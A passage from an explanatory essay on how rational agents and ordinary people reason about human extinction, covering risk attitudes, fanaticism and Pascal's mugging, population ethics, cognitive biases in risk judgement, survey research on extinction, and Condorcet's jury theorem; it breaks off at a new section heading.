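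Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that the cautious agent should work towards extinction. It would do better to prevent whatever might make the future terrible, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, because shifting probability from terrible futures to good ones is worth more than shifting it to extinction. Hardly anyone would choose extinction voluntarily, so attempts to cause it would involve violence and probably make a miserable future more likely. This is a good answer to the practical conclusion, but the agents in the original gamble still disagree as much as before. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that if the only options were extinction sooner or later, sooner might still be better. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction and presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

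The cautious rule has odd consequences of its own. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets, with a 30% chance that both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. An agent who uses p² would rather neither gamble took place. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the gamble on the other planet too. If a utopia is worth +100 and a dystopia −100, ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The rule therefore ranks ending now above waiting for a chance to prevent a risk the agent considers unacceptable.

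### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Reasoning by expected value can also lead to strange conclusions. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a vastly larger reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But unless Pascal puts the probability of payment at exactly zero, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the trade worthwhile in expectation. If the wallet is worth 10 and the chance of payment is 1 in 10¹⁵, a promise of 10¹⁷ has an expected value of 100. An agent who always accepts such trades, however small the chance, is called a fanatic.

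Buchak's kind of caution doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger. Squaring the probability turns 1 in 10¹⁵ into 1 in 10³⁰, so the mugger just has to promise more. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that risk-weighting avoids this result only if there is also a limit on how valuable an outcome can be, or if the agent all but ignores very small probabilities.

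Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the dilemma with a deathbed bargain. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten at almost no extra risk. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. Accepting them all is recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You could also hold that every ticket is better than the one before while the last is no better than the first, but then "better than" is not transitive, and they mostly set that option aside.

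Timidity has implausible consequences. Suppose there is a ceiling on how good a life can be, and 10 billion happy years come very close to it. One coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Near the ceiling, the extra years add almost no value, so the timid agent chooses the first toss to avoid a one-in-two chance of one more second of misery. If the ceiling applies to the world as a whole, the value of helping people in poverty depends on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies, because a world already near its maximum has little room for improvement.

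An agent could instead ignore every probability below some threshold, say 1 in 100,000. The simplest version of this rule fails because any outcome described in enough detail has a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Under this version, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is still at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

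The reckless agent faces different problems. Suppose our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. They could use their resources to build a superb finite world, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search for infinite value, and keep searching as their hopes shrink. Recklessness also allows a gamble to be better than every one of its possible results. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Whatever the agent wins, it will prefer another game to the prize.

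*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the fanatical verdict as the lesser evil. One of its cases is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria and spending it on speculative physics with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bednets, but he distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

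An agent without bias would be a fanatic if the recoil from fanaticism is the same error on a smaller scale, but would keep that recoil if it reflects a reasonable view about which gambles are worth taking. The experiments don't show which is true, since a person can learn to take 1% risks seriously and still refuse a bet at odds of 1 in 10¹⁵. Wilkinson therefore relies more on the problems with avoiding fanaticism. In his main example, an unfanatical agent may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt to judge which of two options is better, even though neither option can change what happened there. Other philosophers have objected to this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

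The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a middle way called permissivism. According to a forum *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an agent's preferences may be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. On that view, perfect reasoning does not settle some of these choices.

### When the sum has no answer

So far each gamble has had an expected value, even if an infinite one. The Pasadena game has none. It pays +2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, +8/3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and multiplying each prize by its probability gives

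1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. But the game doesn't require this order, and rearranging the terms can make the sum approach any number.

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that humanity's prospects may have the same defect. Suppose civilisation spreads to places so far apart that no disaster can reach all of them, and each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out. Enormous totals of value are then improbable, but not improbable enough to stop the good possibilities from adding up to infinity. If life in these settlements might instead be miserable, the bad possibilities add up to minus infinity, and the two can't be combined into an expected value. This is so even if happiness is more likely than misery. The model may well be wrong, but if there is any chance above zero that it is right,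 the future as a whole has no expected value.

An agent with no principle beyond expected value could not even conclude that saving a child is better than doing nothing. Wilkinson therefore proposes an extension of the theory that restores such comparisons and still supports longtermism. A suitable attitude to risk would also solve the problem, though it might undermine longtermism. So agents who have coherent probabilities and agree that plain expected value has failed can still disagree about how to repair it.

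### Whose lives count, and how much suffering matters

Agents can also agree about risk but disagree about value. Suppose a government can either save 10 million people from a disease for certain or lower the chance of imminent extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the second policy saves 8 million of them on average, so an agent who counts only present people chooses the first. Another agent also counts people who might never exist, and expects a trillion of them if humanity survives. This agent chooses the second policy because it adds a further billion lives on average.

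Some people hold an intermediate view: a possible person's misery would be a reason not to create them, but their happiness wouldn't be a reason to create them. In the original gamble, an agent with this view gives the good future a value of 0 and the terrible one −100, so survival is worth −40. People who hold this view must either accept that extinction would be better for future people or find another reason to value survival, such as the interests of people already alive.

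Views that ignore possible people also make some ordinary policies hard to assess. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recall Parfit's observation that many policies affect who will be born as well as how well off people are. If a country uses up its resources, its citizens in 200 years will be poorer, but under another policy those particular people would never have existed. An agent who objects only to harming particular people finds it hard to explain what the country did wrong.

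In the gamble, a terrible future is exactly as bad as a good one is good. An agent who gives suffering more than one and a half times the weight of happiness will therefore prefer extinction, even if it follows expected value and so is neutral about risk. With Pettigrew's much more favourable odds, suffering would need to count for about a hundred times as much as happiness. Art and scientific discovery might favour survival, by making a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. Pettigrew calculates that they would have to multiply the value of the happy future by more than about two and a half for the agent with a power of 1.5 to prefer survival.

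Values affect what an agent can learn from history. Longtermists infer from centuries of rising human well-being that the future will probably be good. But as Pettigrew points out, the well-being of livestock has fallen sharply over the same period, while their numbers have risen sharply. Someone who gives animals much weight will find the same history less encouraging.

An agent unsure which values are right might hedge by giving each moral theory a probability and maximising expected utility across all of them. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under fairly weak assumptions, any confidence at all in a reckless theory then makes the agent reckless. The reckless theory's stakes have no upper limit, so they eventually outweigh those of every moderate theory. The agent could instead act on the theory it considers most likely, but careful reasoners also disagree about which method to use.

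### Probabilities without a track record

Coherence requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change in the right way as evidence comes in, but it doesn't determine which probabilities the agent starts with. This usually matters little, because people who start far apart about a coin or a medicine converge after a few thousand tosses or patients. There is no similar series of observations for existential risks, so people who start far apart about them can stay far apart.

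Suppose two agents think that the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 1% or 0.01%. One begins with 50% confidence in the higher figure and the other with 90%. Eighty years without a nuclear war are more than twice as likely if the lower figure is right. After observing them, the first agent's confidence in the higher figure falls to 31% and the second's to 80%, so they still disagree even though neither has made a mistake. We can have even less evidence of this kind about extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

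An agent's estimate of the existential risk from AI depends heavily on the comparison they start with. Someone who thinks first of earlier inventions, none of which ended humanity, will begin with a much lower probability than someone who thinks of what happened to other species when humans arrived. Research on how AI systems behave can bring their estimates closer, but the two will also disagree about how far results from today's systems apply to more powerful ones.

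Some philosophers think a body of evidence supports only one probability, and would therefore deny that both agents can be right. Wilkinson distinguishes this evidential probability from an agent's own degree of confidence. If it exists, at least one agent has made an error, but there is no agreed way to calculate it for an event without precedent. The difficulty is worst for the tiny probabilities in the mugging, because we could not distinguish 1 in 10¹⁵ from 1 in 10²⁰ using any feasible set of observations.

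### The case for expected value

Even so, expected value is not an arbitrary choice. Its most rigorous defence dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as though it maximises expected utility. The most disputed condition is roughly that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

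Many people violate this condition in the Allais paradox, which Mogensen describes. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, and under the condition this removal should make no difference. Defenders of expected utility consider these preferences a mistake, while Buchak thinks it is reasonable to value certainty in this way, as her rule permits. The proof can't settle this disagreement because it assumes the condition.

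It also proves less than longtermists need. Utility need not rise in proportion to the number of happy lives. An agent that gives the terrible future a utility of −200 and prefers extinction to the gamble is perfectly consistent. An agent whose utility has a ceiling is also consistent.

Another defence is that, over enough independent gambles, an agent who always follows expected value will almost certainly do better than one who follows a different rule. An insurer, or a transport ministry that makes thousands of decisions about road safety, therefore has good reason to follow expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and don't have time for their gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that the world's fortunes depend on the choices of countless agents, so even fanatical bets would eventually succeed if enough people made them.

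That reply is weaker when the risk is extinction. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁵, a billion independent attempts have only about a one in a million chance of a single success. Attempts to protect humanity are also not independent, since thousands of donors who fund the same approach to AI safety will succeed or fail together. Most importantly, results can average out only if the gambles continue, and extinction ends them. If humanity accepts a 1% risk of extinction a hundred times, it has only a 37% chance of surviving. An expected value calculation can include that loss, but the long run then gives no separate reason to follow the calculation.

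The most useful defence for politics is that real policies seldom resemble Pascal's mugging. Shulman and Thornley's package was supposed to have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and governments routinely pay for much smaller reductions in each citizen's risk of death. A policy of ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't rule the package out, because Beckstead and Thomas's version ignores outcomes that are extremely unlikely, and the catastrophe has a probability of nearly 2% a decade. This defence fails for projects justified by a minuscule chance of securing 10⁵² future lives. It also doesn't apply to the disputes about caution and suffering, which arose at odds of 60 to 40.

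### What evidence can settle

Evidence can sometimes end a disagreement without changing anyone's values. In the original gamble, each agent has a point at which it would switch from extinction to survival:

| Agent | Value of survival if the chance of a good future is 60% | Chance of a good future at which survival equals extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | +20 | 50% |
| Gives suffering double weight | −20 | 67% |
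| Weights probabilities by p² | −28 | 71% |
| Counts possible people's misery but not their happiness | −40 | 100% |

If research showed that the chance of a good future was 80%, the first three agents would all choose survival. At 60% they disagree, and confirming the 60% more accurately wouldn't resolve the disagreement. No evidence would make the fourth agent prefer survival for the sake of future people. To prefer survival, it would have to change its values or give weight to the people alive now, whom the gamble leaves out.

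Questions of fact include how likely an engineered pandemic is, how much a monitoring network would reduce that risk and whether dangers will fade after this century, even if the evidence comes slowly. Whether possible people count and how much more suffering matters than happiness are questions of value. Attitudes to risk and to tiny probabilities are harder to classify. Arguments such as the devil's bargain can show what each attitude commits a person to, and some people change their minds when they see this. But no observation could show that Sheila was wrong to take the 49 birds, and a choice made for everyone has to be made by someone with the right to make it.

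Agents can agree on a policy even if they disagree about all of this. Every agent in the table would welcome a measure that turned some of the terrible futures into good ones. An agent who cares only about people alive today would welcome it too, if it also protected them. They disagree about measures that make survival more likely without making the future better.

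## How people actually judge the risk of extinction

An unbiased agent might care more about suffering than happiness, or more about living people than future ones, but it would always get the arithmetic right, which people often fail to do. When Yudkowsky wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* to explain how people might misjudge a catastrophe, there was no experimental research on extinction itself, so he drew on experiments about other topics, such as causes of death and drowning birds. Psychologists have since repeated several of those experiments, with mixed results, and have begun to ask people about extinction directly.

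### Judging by what comes to mind

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it can mislead. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, yet most people guess the opposite because it is much easier to think of words by their first letter.

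Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found errors of this kind when people judged causes of death. Their participants thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that the errors closely matched the coverage. Yudkowsky infers that people will tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody can remember it happening. He compares them to residents of flood plains, who often treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible.

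Only half of the original finding has held up. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared it with later studies in Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media over-reported dramatic deaths, such as those from homicides and tornadoes, but only the original participants reliably overestimated how common such deaths were. The combined data suggest that people in general don't, though the three main samples had only 204 participants in total. Pachur thinks people rely more on deaths among people they know than on the news. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) found that remembered cases explained people's judgements well, but so did another explanation, that people have a fair sense of how common each danger is but overestimate the rarest and underestimate the most common.

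There is now less reason to think that the news frightens people into misjudging ordinary dangers. Yudkowsky's inference still holds, because nobody knows anyone who died in an extinction.

### Detailed stories

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? In an early experiment, 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

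Professionals make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although adding the invasion could only make the scenario less likely.

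People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Yudkowsky points out that this applies to extinction, which could happen in many different ways. Someone who finds each danger unlikely may conclude too quickly that humanity is safe.

The Linda result has survived much criticism. One objection was that people misread the word "and". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 Americans different versions of the question and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit the description. The average guess was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers and feminists. A clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", made no difference. But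 the effect disappeared for James, a rebellious comic talent from a bohemian family. Participants guessed that 18 people like him would be Republicans and 15 would be both Republicans and artists.

In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that fewer people commit the fallacy when they are paid a little for correct answers, and far fewer when they can also consult one another. But money doesn't always help. In another experiment, 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Yet 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red rather than the same sequence without the first green. The shorter sequence was the better bet because it comes up whenever the longer one does.

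### Large numbers

In the best-known experiment on scope neglect, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and base their answer on that image, whatever the number.

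Willingness to pay also rises much more slowly than the risk when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people would pay for safer water rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky similarly expects that nobody becomes ten times as determined to prevent a catastrophe when its expected death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million.

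The bird study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Exxon paid for it while preparing for litigation over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and had an interest in showing that such surveys can't put a price on environmental damage. In 1994, two large surveys led by the economist Richard Carson, using face-to-face interviews and many visual aids, found that people would pay more to protect more. People also become more sensitive to numbers when they see the small and large versions side by side. An answer of about $80 may be what someone feels able to give to any environmental cause.

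It is also unclear which of the three answers is wrong. If 100 million households each paid these sums, they would spend $4 million per bird to save 2,000 birds and $44,000 per bird to save 200,000. On that reading, people care far too much about the small number of birds. A public that neglects scope might therefore spend too little on extinction and too much on minor dangers.

### Certainty

Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year. If people had judged their own knowledge correctly, about 2% of the answers would have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. After another group received feedback and a long explanation of the problem, their misses fell from 34% to 19%. In a study on causes of death, people who gave odds of a million to one that they were right were wrong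 one time in ten.

Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built on a clay foundation before it failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. In another study, physicians examined 1,531 patients with coughs. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an 88% chance on average, but fewer than 20% of them had it.

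However, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how skill with numbers affects probability judgements, overconfidence shrinks when researchers choose questions representative of a subject. This may be because hand-picked questions include too many misleading ones. Using representative questions does not reduce the conjunction fallacy in the same way.

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way, but the finding is a reason to doubt very confident ones. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance, without statistics or a well-tested model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He mentions the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. The same doubt applies to someone who is 95% sure that humanity will be extinct by 2050.

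### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, predicted that most people would not share his view of the difference. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

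Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and 100% dying as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. People who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is only 1.6 billion, so anyone who chose the second must have been thinking about something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of the future.

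Other participants saw one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

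| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future. More people notice that a species is ending when the victims are zebras, or when the cause is sterility and nobody dies, although the increase for sterility among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. They also warn against treating answers to the plain version of the question as people's considered views. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

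The reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which is the best evidence that they had overlooked something. But half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed after reading it, and some of those who agreed may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. The utopia version draws attention to the future but also describes a better one. A person who answers differently in the two cases hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake, because losing a wonderful future is worse than losing a mediocre one. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

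### How likely, and how important

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't give extinction the very low estimates we would expect if availability made them dismiss dangers that have never happened. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though the samples were small enough that the difference could be random. The median was 6% in a survey of 80 specialists that the paper cites.

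People differ from specialists about the likely causes of extinction. In YouGov's poll *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults could pick up to three. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). Ord thinks AI is the greatest danger, and that asteroids and other natural risks are tiny by comparison. Availability could help explain the public's ordering, since people have seen what nuclear weapons and pandemics do.

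People's views on the importance of extinction depend heavily on the question they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63% agreed. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on it, or more than $10 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's package, by comparison, costs $400 billion over ten years. But when other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

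Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk, which suggests that they thought extinction was fairly likely, but not likely enough to be the top priority.

This isn't obviously a mistake, though it may look like scope neglect. Suppose an American counts only fellow citizens who are alive today. A 5% chance of extinction over a century then means about 16.5 million expected deaths, or 165,000 a year. About 3 million Americans die every year, most of them from disease. This person could sensibly put healthcare first, depending on how many deaths of each kind the government could prevent. That ranking wouldn't be sensible for someone who also counts trillions of future people,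 but the two disagree about whose lives matter.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This made extinction look larger by comparison, and the median chance of extinction at which participants thought preventing it should come first fell from 20% to 9.5%. But their priorities hardly changed when they compared extinction directly with healthcare, education and other issues.

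In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. Coleman and colleagues then told them to apply the method to extinction. They gave extinction the same priority as people who had received no training, and their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% compared with 12%. Perhaps they could not apply the method to such a strange case, or had already been doing something similar without the training. Coleman and colleagues think it plausible that these priorities are fairly fixed and don't depend much on calculation.

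### Dividing effort between several dangers

Some decisions about existential risk have a right answer once the goal is clear. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, one with a 90% chance of causing extinction and the other with a 10% chance. Its chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Reducing the larger risk by ten percentage points raises this to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Reducing the smaller risk by ten points eliminates it, but raises the chance of survival only to 0.1 × 1, or 10%, because the larger danger is still 90% likely to cause extinction.

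Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the general rule for dividing money among dangers. Let s be the chance of surviving a danger and a the amount that a given sum of money would add to that chance. Spending the money multiplies the chance of surviving every danger by (s + a)/s, or 1 + a/s. The money should therefore go to the danger with the lowest ratio of s to a, meaning one that is severe, cheap to reduce, or both. As spending makes that danger less severe, its ratio rises. Once it reaches the next lowest ratio, further money should go to both dangers so that their ratios stay equal.

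The rule sometimes favours a much smaller improvement. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% would make the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% would make it 3.2%.

In experiments by Elga and colleagues, Americans played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three disasters. The researchers told participants how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood, and asked them to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. The experiments used 120 different problems, and 783 people completed the first experiment.

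Participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale from 0, for giving everything to one danger, to 1.10, for an equal split, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this evenness could come from averaging, because if one person backs the first danger and another backs the second, their average looks like a compromise. But participants also gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive, though they responded fairly well to how cheaply money could reduce a danger. In a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the answers, participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it has in the best allocations, while they gave about four-fifths of the right weight to how much the money would achieve.

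A second experiment, with 1,289 other people, tested two ways of making the problem easier. One version described the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. The other also stated, for each disaster, how many times more likely survival would become if the whole budget went to that danger, so most of the calculation was already done. Neither version produced better allocations. Elga and colleagues suggest instead showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk.

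This mistake matters mainly for people who think some catastrophe is very likely. With Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, the chance of surviving both is 87.3%. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.97 points, and cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises it by 0.90. A government that accepted these figures could ignore the difference and fund whatever reduced risk most cheaply. The experiments assume that every extra dollar achieves as much as the last, but the first precautions are usually the cheapest, which is a good reason to divide money among several risks.

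### From bias to distrust

Many biases push people towards alarm, so the evidence above doesn't show that the public will neglect extinction or that someone else should decide. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death as well as underestimating common ones. Vivid details can also frighten people, just as they can mislead forecasters. One group of business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for insurance against terrorism on the flight home, while another group would pay only $7.44 for insurance that covered the entire trip. A detailed story about how an AI takes over the world may frighten people in the same way.

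Disliking a technology can also make it seem more dangerous. When researchers gave people information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem less useful, people judged it more dangerous, although the information had nothing to do with safety. The reverse happens too, so enthusiasm for a technology can make it seem safe. Even the common belief that people are optimistic about their own lives is doubtful. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* tested that belief and found that the average answer leaned towards pessimism for 12 of 21 misfortunes, though clearly for only four.

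The public's errors justify handing the decision to other people only if those people judge better. Training can help, but the engineers and physicians made errors despite being well trained. People who campaign against existential risk may also depend on the danger being enormous for their donations, careers and reputations. Yudkowsky describes how people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe what they want to believe, but whether it *compels* them to believe what they don't. A campaigner who overstates the value of the work by assuming the long future of a safer world has little reason to look for the error. Companies that profit from a dangerous technology have a motive to understate the danger.

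Yudkowsky offers himself as an example of overconfidence. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish". In Schubert and colleagues' study, 86% of the people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain version of the question. Only 28 of them answered it, and we can't tell from the survey whether the view led them to the work or the work led them to the view. Either way, their agreement is weak evidence that everyone else is biased.

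Some departures from expected value are errors, but others may not be. The conjunction fallacy breaks a rule of probability that hardly anyone would reject after seeing it explained. Overconfident people are wrong about facts that researchers can check. Elga and colleagues told their participants what to aim for, so those who did badly failed by that standard. But Coleman and colleagues did not tell their participants that future people count as much as living ones, and someone who puts healthcare first may simply disagree. Scope neglect is harder to classify, because few people would defend paying the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, but many would defend paying less than a hundred times as much for the larger number.

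One way to tell whether an answer reflects an oversight or a person's values is to show people how their answer conflicts with the standard and see whether they want to change it. The reminder in Schubert and colleagues' study changed many answers, which suggests that some people had overlooked the future. The 15-minute lesson in expected value changed hardly any priorities. Those priorities may express people's values, or the lesson may have been too short.

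Yudkowsky calls awareness of human fallibility "dangerous knowledge" when we apply it only to people who disagree with us. In a study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and their views moved further apart after they read a balanced set of arguments. The students who knew most about politics were especially prone to this, because they had more knowledge to draw on for objections. People can use a list of biases in the same way. Someone who worries about extinction can accuse a sceptic of scope neglect, and the sceptic can reply that the worrier has been swayed by the detail in a story.

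Yudkowsky advises refuting an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology. If there are no factual errors, the psychology hardly matters. Suppose two people disagree about whether an asteroid will hit Earth. One may have watched too many disaster films, and the other may be unable to imagine something that has never happened in human history. Even if both explanations are correct, finding out whether the asteroid will hit still requires calculating its orbit.

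## Whether discussion makes group judgement better

One person's mistakes do less harm when many people decide together and make different mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how strong this effect can be. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right 60% of the time, with one voter's mistake not making another's more likely. Three voters who decide by majority will be right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which comes to 65%. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 90% of the time. The chance approaches certainty as the group grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

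Something similar happens with numerical estimates. At a livestock fair in Plymouth in 1906, visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The statistician Francis Galton collected 787 of the guesses and found that the median was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds more than the actual weight of 1,198.

### Why extinction is a hard case for the theorem

The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 people is right only 2% of the time.

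Shared errors are a less obvious problem. Suppose voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but they all rely on the same evidence. The evidence is good three times in four, and each voter then has a 70% chance of being right. It is misleading one time in four, and each voter's chance then falls to 30%. A large group will be right almost every time the evidence is good and wrong almost every time it is misleading, so it will be right about 75% of the time, whether it has 101 voters or 100 million.

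Both problems are likely to arise with a danger that has never happened. People usually learn to beat a coin toss through practice and correction, which nobody has had in predicting extinction. If people dismiss dangers that they can't remember, most of them may be wrong in the same direction. They also draw on the same few books, films and published estimates. The wording of a question can produce a shared error too, which averaging more answers to the same question would not reveal. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but when they asked for odds, with different examples, it was 1 in 15 million. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) wondered whether wording might partly explain experts' estimates as well.

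The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It can support letting a crowd judge whether a pathogen is likely to escape from a laboratory, but not how much the interests of future people should count, unless that question has a correct answer too.

### When talking helps

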